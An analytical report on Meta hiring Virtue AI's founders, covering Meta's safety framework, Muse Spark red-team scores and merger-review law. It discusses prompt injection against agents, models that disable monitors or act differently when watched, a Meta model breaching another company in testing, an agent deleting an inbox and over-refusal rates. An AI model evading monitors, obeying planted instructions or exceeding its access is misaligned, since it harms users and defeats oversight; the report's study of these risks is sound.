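Meta also had formal safety commitments to meet. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and published its Frontier AI Framework, written in line with them, in February 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. On 8 April 2026, Meta introduced a successor in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* and described it as significantly more rigorous.

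The current rules, set out in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, cover catastrophic risks in three areas:

- **Chemical and biological:** a model helps people make weapons, from amateurs copying known ones to experts developing new ones.
- **Cybersecurity:** a model makes very damaging attacks much cheaper or faster. This includes breaking into well-run networks, exploiting unknown flaws in popular software and running scams on a huge scale.
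- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks for two warning signs, losing the ability to test a model properly before release and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards.

Meta includes a risk only if it meets four conditions: there is a plausible way for the harm to happen, the harm would be catastrophic, people couldn't cause it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and its effects would be immediate or beyond repair.

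For each area, Meta works out how a disaster could happen and then tests whether the model could contribute substantially to it. The tests normally use a version without safeguards, to find the upper limit of the risk. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels based on the results.

| Level before safeguards | What it means | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but couldn't contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Meta may release it |
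| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Tighten access to the model's weights, and release it only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could itself contribute substantially, or releasing it would make a catastrophe possible in a way Meta can't prevent | Restrict the weights further, and continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |

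The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Meta's safeguards. The promise to protect them at the critical level applies only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

The chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk make the main decisions. They assign the level and, after considering the remaining risk, can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The director reports to the chief AI officer, whose approval is required for any release. Wang was chief AI officer when Muse launched, so he was responsible both for judging whether a model was safe enough and for releasing it. Meta's board oversees compliance and staff can report violations anonymously, but the chief AI officer still has a lot of authority.

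The framework contains less about the failures that a personal agent is most likely to produce. If a planted instruction makes Muse forward someone's medical records, that person may suffer badly, but the leak isn't a catastrophe by Meta's definition. The most relevant section for Muse is the one on loss of control, which covers a model that disables its monitors or learns to behave differently when monitored. An agent that found a way around Sentinel would fit that description.

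The framework creates work for people with Virtue's skills. Meta must publish a safety report with each major model, including how well the model resists attack. Meta may need to publish another when new tools or agent software materially increase an existing model's capabilities in the areas the framework covers. A company that releases several models a year for use in agents needs a lot of red teaming.

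### What Meta's tests found

Before the hiring, Meta had published two safety reports on the Muse family. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April, Meta judged Muse Spark's remaining risks acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 3 June, it assigned the same risk levels to a version with several cooperating agents.

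Meta published its next full report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on 9 July, two weeks after news of the hiring. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model high for chemical and biological risk, as it had the original Muse Spark, and could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. It rated loss of control moderate or lower. With safeguards, Meta rated all three risks moderate or lower and released the model.

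The report also shows how easily an attacker could hijack Meta's models. The table lists some of the report's scores for them and for two competitors. In the first four rows, a lower score is safer. The last three rows measure hacking skill, so a higher score means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
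| AgentDojo: prompt injections that succeeded | 11.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan ART: outside red team's attacks that succeeded | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| StrongREJECT v2: jailbreaks that succeeded | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Agentic Misalignment: harmful behaviour by the agent itself | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cybench: hacking challenges solved | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
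| CyberGym: tasks on flaws in real software solved | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| CyScenarioBench: complex attack scenarios solved | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

Prompt injection worked on the original Muse Spark about ten times as often as on GPT-5.5, which made it a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' emails. By version 1.1 Meta had closed most of the gap, though it admitted that the model still trailed the best models in some cases, such as instructions hidden in files. The Virtue team can't have contributed much to this improvement as Meta employees, because the version 1.1 report appeared so soon after they were hired. Meta was already a Virtue customer, so the startup may have helped as a vendor, but there is no public evidence that it did.

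Even a small failure rate matters at Meta's scale. If an attacker sent a malicious email to a million users and the AgentDojo rates held, 119,000 agents running on the original model would obey the email, compared with 7,000 on version 1.1. Meta tested the model without Sentinel and the other safeguards, which would have to stop those 7,000.

The real rate could easily be higher. The indirect attacks that Chen and colleagues tuned succeeded against GPT-5.5 about 15 times as often as those in AgentDojo. The two tests use different tasks and tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 0.7% on AgentDojo is weak evidence that Muse could withstand a determined attacker. Meta advised developers using version 1.1 to add safeguards outside the model, including strict lists of permitted tools.

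By mid-October, Meta had published only a model card for Muse Wonder and promised a full safety report soon. According to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta again couldn't rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again rated the risk that remained with them moderate or lower. Meta also recommended that a person confirm any irreversible action.

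The safety rules are therefore a secondary explanation for the hiring. Meta probably knew by late June that version 1.1 might reach the high level for cybersecurity, since it published the results two weeks later, and it needed people who could test the safeguards. But the safeguards it described for that risk mostly involve refusing hacking requests and watching for users who keep trying. Virtue could help with this, but so could many other firms. Virtue's recent work was on agents that obey the wrong person, a problem that matters much more for Muse than for the framework.

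### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers, which it normally uses to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026) quotes the company's response in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

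Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the next day that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Social Media Today, also citing Anthropic, reported that the government was worried about people misusing the models for cyberattacks.

On 25 June, Axios still could not say when users would get the models back. The block on the Fable line had ended by 9 November, when Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available. The company offered the companion model, Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biomedical organizations that applied for access, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

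In its story on the Virtue hiring, Axios wrote that AI labs were putting more effort into agent security as people asked which models the White House might pull next, and why. Social Media Today, commenting on the Axios story, went further and treated the directive as a reason for the hiring. It also said the new staff would help Meta satisfy regulators, but it offered no evidence of its own about Meta's motives.

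If the government could take a competitor's best models off the market overnight, it could presumably do the same to Meta, which was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Better security might make that less likely, or at least give Meta something to show officials.

But Virtue's products were a poor match for the directive, which restricted access by nationality. A guardrail that detects malicious instructions can't determine a user's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Red teaming would be more relevant to the reported worry about cyberattacks, but Meta's models weren't the obvious next target for a similar directive. Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released the following month, solved 0.5% of the attack scenarios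 in CyScenarioBench, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5. Axios also noted that OpenAI had widened access to its cybersecurity tools in the same week as the hiring without attracting similar scrutiny.

The dates are the bigger problem for this explanation. Axios reported the hiring only 13 days after the directive. Leiphone described a much slower process, in which Meta began as a customer, used Virtue's technology for some time and gradually became interested in the team. The article doesn't date these steps, but they and the team's discussions about its research freedom and its obligations to other customers would be hard to fit into 13 days. The directive is very unlikely to have given Meta's executives the idea, though it may have made them quicker to approve the deal or more willing to pay for it.

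## How the deal was arranged

Meta hired people from Virtue AI, and the startup stayed in business under new managers with the same two lead investors. Nobody has reported that Meta bought any shares in the company. The deal was therefore a team hire, often called an acquihire, although some coverage called it an acquisition. Neither company has said what Meta paid or whether any of the money went to Virtue's investors.

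### From customer to employer

Leiphone published the only detailed account of how the deal came about, told largely from Li's side. Meta moved gradually from customer to employer, starting with a strategic partnership in which Virtue first had to show that its products were useful.

Leiphone reported that Meta was not the only company to raise the idea of an acquisition, but it didn't name the others or say whether any of them made an offer. No second source has confirmed this claim, which also makes the team look sought after. If the other companies were serious, the founders could have used their interest to bargain with Meta for better pay or more freedom.

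Before joining Meta, the team members worried about how independent their research would be, whether they would stay together, what would happen to the products and what they owed their existing customers. Above all, they wanted to know whether they could influence Meta's core systems or would be limited to peripheral work. According to Leiphone, they chose Meta because the company's product plans, organization and security needs best matched the team's work.

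Some of these aims conflicted. The more of the team moved together, the fewer people remained to improve the products and help the customers who had already paid for them. Selling the whole company would have avoided this in principle, because the buyer would have taken on the products and contracts too.

### The company left behind

Virtue named Sohaib Shaikh chief executive and kept Daniel Le as chief financial and operating officer. The company announced both decisions, along with the departures of Li and Koyejo, in a notice titled *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*.

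Both executives were fairly new. Shaikh had joined as head of sales in April 2026 after more than eight years at the business software company C3 AI, where he rose to group vice president of sales. Le had arrived in early 2026 from dbt Labs, a data software company, where he had also been chief financial officer. Before that, he ran finance and operations at Zoom.

A sales executive and a finance executive now ran a company that had grown out of its founders' research. They may have suited a startup with finished products and many potential customers, but Virtue also needed researchers to keep its products up to date, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate agents. Guestrin, its chief scientist, could have supplied some of that expertise if he stayed, but the company didn't mention him in the notice.

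It didn't mention Song or Meta either. There is no public information on whether she kept her seat on Virtue's board after joining Meta.

The copy of the notice on a security trade site is undated. Virtue must have written it after Shaikh arrived in April, probably around the time of the June hiring, since it describes Li and Koyejo as leaving.

Virtue also advertised 600% growth over the previous year. Taken literally, that means a sevenfold increase, but the company didn't say what had grown or from what starting point. If it was revenue, Virtue might have gone from $1 million to $7 million or from $10 million to $70 million, and a startup that has just lost most of its founders would have very different prospects in each case.

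### Acquisition or team hire?

Axios presented the deal as an example of "hiring a discrete team as opposed to an entire company". Leiphone used the Chinese word for an acquisition in its headline, but its article said the deal's form was closer to the team acquisitions common in Silicon Valley.

Axios' description is better. Virtue appointed its own chief executive, kept selling to other businesses and still described itself as backed by Walden Catalyst and Lightspeed. If Meta had bought Virtue, Meta would have owned the products and decided who ran the company.

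This doesn't rule out a side deal. Meta could have licensed Virtue's software or bought a minority stake without taking control. Gold reported that Meta's spokesperson called the deal an "arrangement" in October, which could mean recruitment alone or something more elaborate.

### What the companies didn't disclose

Axios reported in June that the terms were undisclosed, and no later account has filled them in. Four facts are missing:

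- what Meta paid, beyond the salaries and shares it presumably gave its new employees
- how many people moved
- whether Meta got a licence to Virtue's technology
- whether Virtue's investors received anything

The team that joined Meta was probably small by the company's standards. Even if Virtue had reached its target of about 50 employees and half of them had gone to Meta, about 25 people would have moved.

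The missing licence matters more because Virtue's code and test data normally belong to Virtue, whoever wrote them, so Li's team couldn't simply take them to Meta. Meta may have kept using the products under its existing customer contract, but it would probably have needed a broader agreement to change the code or build the products into its own agent. Without one, Meta got the team's knowledge and published research but would have had to write much of the software again.

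### How team hires work

In a team hire, the money goes mainly to the people who move, whereas in an ordinary acquisition the buyer pays the startup's shareholders, who usually include its founders, staff and investors. The people hired typically get a salary, perhaps a signing bonus, and shares in the new employer that become theirs over several years. The employer can choose whom it hires and doesn't have to take on the startup's debts, contracts or other staff.

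Investors can do badly out of this kind of deal. Suppose they have put $50 million into a startup and own 40% of it. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out taxes and the special terms investors often negotiate.

If investors own 40% of a startup and a larger company buys it for $200 million, the investors get $80 million and everyone else gets $120 million. If the larger company instead hires the team for $120 million in pay, the team does just as well, but the investors get nothing and still own 40% of a startup that has lost its most valuable employees.

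The larger company can partly fix this by also paying the startup for a licence to its technology. If the fee is $50 million and the startup passes it all on to its investors, they get back what they put in. They still receive $30 million less than they would have in the sale, while the larger company spends $170 million instead of $200 million.

Investors often can't stop a startup's staff from leaving, especially in California, where most noncompete agreements are unenforceable. But founders may want investors to get something so that they will back the founders' next company, and the larger company may want the same to avoid a lawsuit over the startup's technology.

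Many of the best-known deals in AI combine hiring with a licence or an investment. Amazon, for example, licensed the technology of the startup Adept AI and hired its founders and some of its team, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips. People often call these larger deals "reverse acquihires".

Virtue's investors may have needed less compensation than most because they still had shares in a company with products, customers and a new chief executive. But three of the four people they had originally backed were gone, and Meta had plenty of money to compensate the investors. Without figures, it's impossible to tell whether they did well or badly.

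Meta also likely had a business reason to hire the team instead of buying the whole company. Virtue sold security products to Meta's competitors. If Meta had owned Virtue, it would have had to either keep serving those competitors, many of which would probably have left anyway, or shut down a growing business.

### US merger review

US law treats buying a company differently from hiring its staff. The Clayton Act bans purchases of a company's shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the government about large purchases before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department now review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys (2026).

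The notification rules apply only when a company buys shares or assets, as the think tank American Action Forum points out, so a team hire can avoid advance review however much it costs. A licence complicates this, because some licences give the buyer so much control over a technology that they resemble a purchase. Companies that want to stay outside the rules tend to use non-exclusive licences, which leave the startup free to license the same technology to others.

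A deal can be illegal even if nobody had to report it. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) that the agencies can investigate and challenge such deals. It advises companies to consider writing down why they didn't report a team hire, in case an agency later decides that the hire was really a purchase of assets.

The FTC was worried about this kind of deal well before Meta hired the Virtue team. In 2021, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, warned that technology companies might be structuring deals to avoid notifying regulators. In a January 2026 television interview, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was starting to examine whether companies were using AI team hires to get around merger review. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) covered the interview.

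Ferguson said no single rule could determine when hiring a team becomes an acquisition, though the FTC might issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Mark Meador, another commissioner, worried that large companies might hire people mainly to keep them away from rivals. In a speech that WilmerHale quoted, he called this "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

In February, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal also wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department, urging them not to let certain hiring deals escape the usual reviews, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In these deals, large technology companies hired a smaller competitor's best people while licensing its technology or buying a minority stake. Meta's investment in Scale AI was one of the letter's three examples.

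On 25 March, the two agencies asked the public whether the notification rules needed to change, including whether they adequately covered team hires and licences. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) described unreported deals that left a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies took comments until 26 May.

The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official went further and said that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). This is probably too strong as a general explanation, because a company may want a startup's engineers but not its sales staff, office lease or customers, even if merger review didn't exist.

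A new rule would be hard to write because companies hire from each other every day, sometimes several people at once, and most of these moves have nothing to do with mergers. The law firm Davis Polk warned that a badly drafted rule could force companies to report large numbers of ordinary transactions. A workable rule would probably have to depend on the share of a startup's key people who leave, the size of any licence payment and whether the startup can still compete.

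Ferguson returned to the subject on 18 June, a week before Axios reported the Virtue hiring. He told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that the FTC had become better at finding out about team hires before they closed. This matters because a court can't easily restore the old startup once employees have moved and started sharing what they know.

Silicon Valley companies had been hiring small startup teams, often just a handful of engineers, since at least the 2000s. He was alarmed specifically by the recent deals worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He was less worried that companies were buying AI rivals to shut them down. With so much competition among model developers, he thought they were more likely to want the technology for their own products.

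By these standards, the Virtue hiring was probably a low priority. Even an outright purchase would have passed the $133.9 million threshold only if Meta had paid about four and a half times the $30 million that Virtue had raised. AI startups sell for such prices, so Virtue might have been worth that much, but the deal was far smaller than the billion-dollar ones that worried Ferguson. Neither agency is publicly known to have looked into it.

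The competition question would also have been unusual because Virtue wasn't trying to compete with Meta's models or social networks. The possible harm was that other AI developers might lose a good supplier of security testing. That would be hard to prove while Virtue was still selling its products and many other companies offered something similar.

Larger deals face more risk. Justice Department officials are looking into whether Nvidia chose the form of its deal with Groq to escape a merger review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, which cites a New York Times report. The department opened the inquiry soon after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025. It has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines.

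### Meta's other deals

Meta used several kinds of deal to obtain AI talent and technology in the year before it hired the Virtue team. The table compares three of them with the Virtue hiring.

| Startup | Date of deal | What Meta did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | June 2025 | Paid $14.3 billion for 49% and hired the chief executive, Alexandr Wang | Scale stayed in business under an interim chief executive and later a permanent one |
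| Manus | December 2025 | Bought the company | China ordered the companies to unwind the purchase |
| Dreamer | March 2026 | Hired the founders and team | Dreamer's backers were to get their money back |
| Virtue AI | June 2026 | Hired three of the four founders and other staff | Virtue stayed in business under new management; any payment to investors is unknown |

The Scale AI deal was the largest and the hardest to classify. Meta got a new head for its AI division and nearly half of an important supplier, but not formal control of the company. Eleven public interest groups asked the FTC to investigate (Public Citizen, *FTC Should Investigate Meta's Acquisition of Scale AI*). They called the investment a de facto vertical acquisition, meaning Meta had in effect bought a supplier, and argued that Meta had deliberately exploited gray areas in merger law.

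Meta acquired Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents that began in China, through a conventional purchase. That gave the Chinese government a specific transaction to object to, and in 2026 it ordered the parties to reverse the deal. A government has fewer ways to reverse a team hire because it cannot return employees to their old company, but it can still investigate the deal or stop people from travelling.

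Meta's hiring of the Dreamer team is the closest match. Axios also compared the two deals, and both teams joined the same division to work on agents or their security. The terms of the Dreamer deal were also undisclosed, but Bloomberg reported that Dreamer's backers would be paid back, so Meta was evidently willing to see a startup's investors repaid when it hired the team. It may have done the same for Virtue's investors, but it had less reason to because they still owned a working business.

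### A tester for rival labs

Before three of its founders joined Meta in June 2026, Virtue's customers included several of Meta's competitors. The startup disclosed in January 2026 that its platform's users included Nvidia, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, SiliconANGLE reported. It had also worked with Anthropic.

An outside tester learns things an AI developer would not want a competitor to know, possibly including which attacks get past a new model's defences, which weaknesses the developer has decided not to fix and what it plans to release next. Leiphone reported that Virtue had worked with leading AI labs to evaluate the security of models and agents, so at least some of its work for them went beyond selling a content filter.

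The hiring could hurt these customers even if nobody revealed a secret. According to Leiphone, a company's own red team can work with developers throughout a project, while an outside team brings an independent view and can find what insiders have missed. After the hiring, Li and her colleagues could no longer give that independent view of Meta's models, and OpenAI and Google would have been very unlikely to ask a Meta employee to test theirs. They would have had to rely on whoever remained at Virtue or find another tester.

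Virtue was still an independent company. As far as anyone has reported, Meta didn't control it, and a Virtue employee who tested an OpenAI model in July 2026 would have answered to Shaikh, not Meta. This is a good answer to concerns about Meta's influence on new tests. It would be weaker if Meta had secretly become a shareholder or was paying for a large licence, because Virtue would then have had a financial reason to please Meta.

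It doesn't cover what the departing staff already knew. They presumably had to keep customers' information confidential after they left, but a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against general know-how. Someone who remembers that a certain kind of attack worked well on three competitors' agents will naturally try it on Meta's, and may not think of this as using confidential information.

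Two things reduce the problem. First, Virtue offered versions of its software that ran on a customer's own computers or in a private section of a cloud service, so customers who used those may have shared very little with Virtue's staff. Second, test results go out of date quickly. Meta's own model became far harder to hijack from one version to the next, so a list of attacks that worked on the old version would soon have lost most of its value.

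Like Virtue, Scale AI remained a separate company after its founder went to Meta, but that did not reassure the Meta competitors that bought its training data. Within days of Meta's investment in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it had begun to reduce that work before the investment.

Scale has since shifted its focus from data toward building AI applications for companies and governments. Axios reported in *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months. In July 2026, Scale hired Francis deSouza, the former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. In The Next Web's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) saw the choice of an experienced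 seller of business software as a sign of that shift.

There is little evidence that losing the big AI labs forced Scale to change. Many AI companies were moving into business applications at the time, and deSouza told Axios that he expected demand for data labeling to keep growing too.

Google's reaction is more useful evidence because it came so quickly. It suggests that formal independence isn't enough to keep a competitor as a customer. But Virtue's customers had less reason to leave than Scale's did. Meta owned 49% of Scale, so Google's payments to Scale increased the value of a competitor's investment. Nobody has reported a similar stake in Virtue.

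Scale's work could reveal what a lab was trying to teach its next model. Virtue's information may have been more sensitive, because a red-teaming report could reveal how to break the lab's current model. A customer worried about that would have gained little by leaving after the hiring, since the people who had seen its results were already at Meta.

No Virtue customer has publicly said that it left because of the hiring or that it decided to stay. A cautious customer could have asked Virtue which people who had worked on its tests had gone to Meta, whether Meta had a financial interest in Virtue, and whether Virtue would delete the customer's old results. The safest way to deal with weaknesses those people already knew about was to fix them.

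## The work the team was hired to do

Dawn Song gave the most specific public description of the team's job when she announced on 25 June 2026, the day Axios reported the hiring, that she was joining MSL as Vice President of AI Research to work on the safety and security of frontier models and agents. Meta was vaguer in the memo that Axios saw, telling staff that "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational", in reference to the AI products it ships to billions of people and the agents it was building.

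That sentence could describe almost any safety job at Meta. The published part of the memo doesn't name a product, a deadline or a decision the team could make. Song's post is more useful because it mentions models as well as agents, and the two need somewhat different work. To make a model harder to manipulate, a company usually has to change how it trains it. The company can also make an agent safer by changing the software around the model, for example by giving the agent fewer permissions.

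Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* ("Dawn Song, the top name in computer security, joins Meta") gives the same title for Song. Hale (2026), in *'The goal is not to replace humans'*, called her Meta's new "AI research chief", which overstated her role because Rob Fergus ran FAIR and Wang ran MSL as a whole. Nobody has reported how many people worked for Song.

Her job may have included making agents more useful. Hale reported that she saw "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier and considered many benchmarks irrelevant. About two weeks before the move, her Berkeley group had released Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether agents can do economically valuable work across many fields. "AI Research" is also a broad title for someone who works only on security. Still, most of what is known about the hiring suggests a focus on security.

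Axios understood the purpose of the hiring as strengthening security around agents. Social Media Today's *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (2026), based on the Axios story, described the purpose as improving internal testing and model safety.

### What Li wanted to work on

Li's views come from the Leiphone article, which mostly paraphrases her. Koyejo, who went to a different part of the lab from the other two, doesn't appear to have said anything in public about his job at Meta.

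According to Leiphone, Meta could use all of the team's experience for its personal agents, from red teaming to governance. Leiphone also set out what a security system has to know before an agent acts for someone:

- the context in which the agent is acting
- whom it is acting for
- whether it has permission
- whether it should ask first
- whether anyone can trace the action afterwards

It can be harder than it looks to tell whether Muse should act on a request it reads. Suppose Muse reads an email in which the user's sister suggests dinner on Saturday and asks for a table at a particular restaurant. The sister isn't an attacker, and the user may well want the table. But the restaurant would charge a deposit to the user's card, and the user hasn't asked for anything, so Muse should probably check before paying. A filter that looks for malicious text wouldn't help, because the email contains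 none.

Song's early research suggests one approach. Wallstreetcn singled out her 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis, a technique that marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through a running program. If marked data reaches somewhere dangerous, such as a command, the software can raise an alarm. Similarly, an agent could read and summarise the sister's email freely but need the user's approval for any payment that resulted from it. There is no evidence that the team built this at Meta, though it would have been a natural thing for Song to try.

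Li also thought companies should start security work much earlier. According to Leiphone, she saw it as part of designing the product, its permissions and its use of tools, not only a check before launch. Leiphone also favoured including safety tests in each round of model development.

This helps explain why the team cared so much about influencing Meta's core systems. A red team that first sees an agent a week before launch can still find a way to steal someone's email, but by then it is probably too late to question whether the agent needed access to the whole inbox.

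### Friedman's products and Fergus's research

Meta divided the founders between two executives. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to Fergus, according to Axios.

Friedman ran Products and Applied Research, the team responsible for turning models and research into consumer products, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. Fergus led FAIR, which worked on longer-term projects. These roles date from a reorganization in August 2025, when Wang also took charge of TBD Lab, which develops Meta's language models, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. A fourth team handled infrastructure.

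Both executives reported to Wang under that structure, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. But *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organization chart by Mann and Huang updated in January 2026, still listed Friedman and Wang as the lab's joint leaders, so Friedman may have had more independence than the August structure suggests.

Meta hasn't explained why it divided the founders, so any account of the effects is inference from what the two executives ran.

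Working under Friedman was probably an advantage for Li and Song. If they found that Muse was too willing to forward emails, he could presumably order a fix or hold back the feature, while a researcher at FAIR could only recommend doing so. But Friedman was also responsible for releasing products, so Li and Song would have been raising objections with someone who had a strong reason to launch on time.

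Koyejo was probably freer to do long research than Friedman's people, but less likely to have records of how agents behave in real use. FAIR was known for publishing its research and giving staff a level of independence similar to a university's, according to The American Bazaar. That suits work on measurement, which can take a long time and produce unwelcome findings. He could have studied, for example, whether a low score on a prompt-injection test means that an agent is safe when it reads a stranger's email. To do that properly he would have needed the records of real use, and his answer might have come months after the launch it was relevant to.

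FAIR had become less isolated. Wang told staff in August 2025 that it would be an "innovation engine" and pass its research directly to TBD Lab, The American Bazaar reported. Koyejo may therefore have found it easier than Li and Song did to reach the people training the models. None of the three reported directly to Wang. If Li wanted Meta to train its next model on a new kind of attack, she would probably have needed another team's cooperation.

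The arrangement gave the founders some of what they had wanted, with influence over core systems in Friedman's organization and freedom to do research at FAIR, but they had to split up to get both. This may not have mattered much from day to day, since people in different departments often talk, but it would have mattered in a dispute. If Koyejo concluded that a test was misleading and Friedman's team wanted to rely on it for a launch, the first manager above both sides would have been Wang.

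### Agents, models and frontier risk

Public statements about the team's duties cover three areas: agent security, model safety and alignment, and frontier risk. The table groups the statements by area.

| Who described the work | Security of agents | Safety and alignment of models | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's memo, June | Mentions increasingly capable agents | General aim of safe, reliable and trustworthy systems | Not mentioned in the published part |
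| Song, June | Safety and security of agents | Safety and security of frontier models | Not named, though her wording could include it |
| Axios, June | The main purpose of the hiring | Not discussed separately | Mentioned only as background, through Anthropic's models |
| Social Media Today, June | Not discussed separately | Internal testing and model safety | Understanding the threats posed by Meta's own models |
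| Leiphone, July | Personal agents, red teaming and live protection | Model security and governance | Not described as a duty at Meta |
| Meta's spokesperson, October | Not mentioned | Safety and alignment, as aims of the whole lab | An aim of the whole lab |

There is strong evidence that Meta hired the team to work on agent security. Meta, Song and Leiphone all connected the hiring with agents, and Virtue had been working on agent security most recently. The evidence that the team would also work on model safety is good but general. Song mentioned models explicitly, but nobody said whether the team would train them, test them or write rules for them.

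The evidence for frontier risk is the weakest of the three. Meta used the term only in October, when its spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. He was describing the lab after the team had left, so his remark doesn't show what Meta had asked the team to do.

In June, Social Media Today came close to describing frontier-risk work, but it was giving its own opinion of Meta's motives. Leiphone used the Chinese term for "frontier risks" when discussing Virtue's customers, but its examples were prompt injection, misuse of models and attacks on agents, most of which belong under agent security. Song's phrase "frontier models" refers to how advanced the models are, and many of their problems, such as rudeness or bad medical advice, have nothing to do with catastrophe.

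Meta had work to do in all three areas, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* shows where its models were weak. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its own user, the model complied 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Part of this gap reflects a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refused 16.5% of the harmless requests in the same test, while Opus refused 37.5%, so making Meta's agent as strict as Opus would have annoyed many users. Meta needed to block harmful requests without blocking so many ordinary ones, which was very close to what Virtue did for its customers.

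Muse Spark 1.1 scored 49.2 on Meta's internal test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus scored 32.4, and lower is presumably better. Leiphone treated sycophancy as a matter of alignment and trust as well as user experience, since a model that always agrees can reinforce a user's mistaken judgment. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta had also promised to publish a description of how each of its most advanced models should behave, covering honesty, following instructions and accepting shutdown, and then to measure how well the model matches it. Koyejo would have been a good person to work on that measurement, but it is unknown whether he did.

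Assessing biological risk required different expertise. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 63.2 on a test of evading the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous DNA, up from 54.1 for the previous version. According to the evaluation report, Meta used consultants with decades of experience in biodefence and biosecurity for its chemical and biological tests. Li, Song and Koyejo are computer scientists who could have tested whether an attacker could get past the model's refusals, but they weren't the obvious people to judge how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon. Cybersecurity suited them much better, especially Song.

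A real incident could involve all three kinds of work. In September, Axios reported that one of Meta's models had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. An agent-security researcher would ask why the contractor was able to connect the model to the internet. An alignment researcher would ask whether the model was following its instructions when it broke in, and a frontier-risk team would worry about what a more capable model could do with the same access. Axios didn't say when the breach happened or who investigated it, so it is unclear whether the Virtue team was involved.

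### Who could stop a release

Song had a senior title, but no known document gave her or the other founders authority over frontier-risk decisions. Meta's framework assigns those decisions to Wang, as chief AI officer, and to the Director of Alignment and Risk.

Meta published the second version of the framework in April, more than two months before the hiring, so it could hardly have mentioned the team. Meta was still citing that version in July, which suggests it had not changed the rules after the hiring. Nobody has reported that Meta gave one of the founders a new post or either of the two existing ones.

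The Director of Alignment and Risk may be Summer Yue, whose mishap with an OpenClaw agent went viral. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* calls her both MSL's director of alignment and its director of safety and alignment, and both titles are close to the one in the framework. Either way, MSL already had someone in charge of alignment when the Virtue team arrived.

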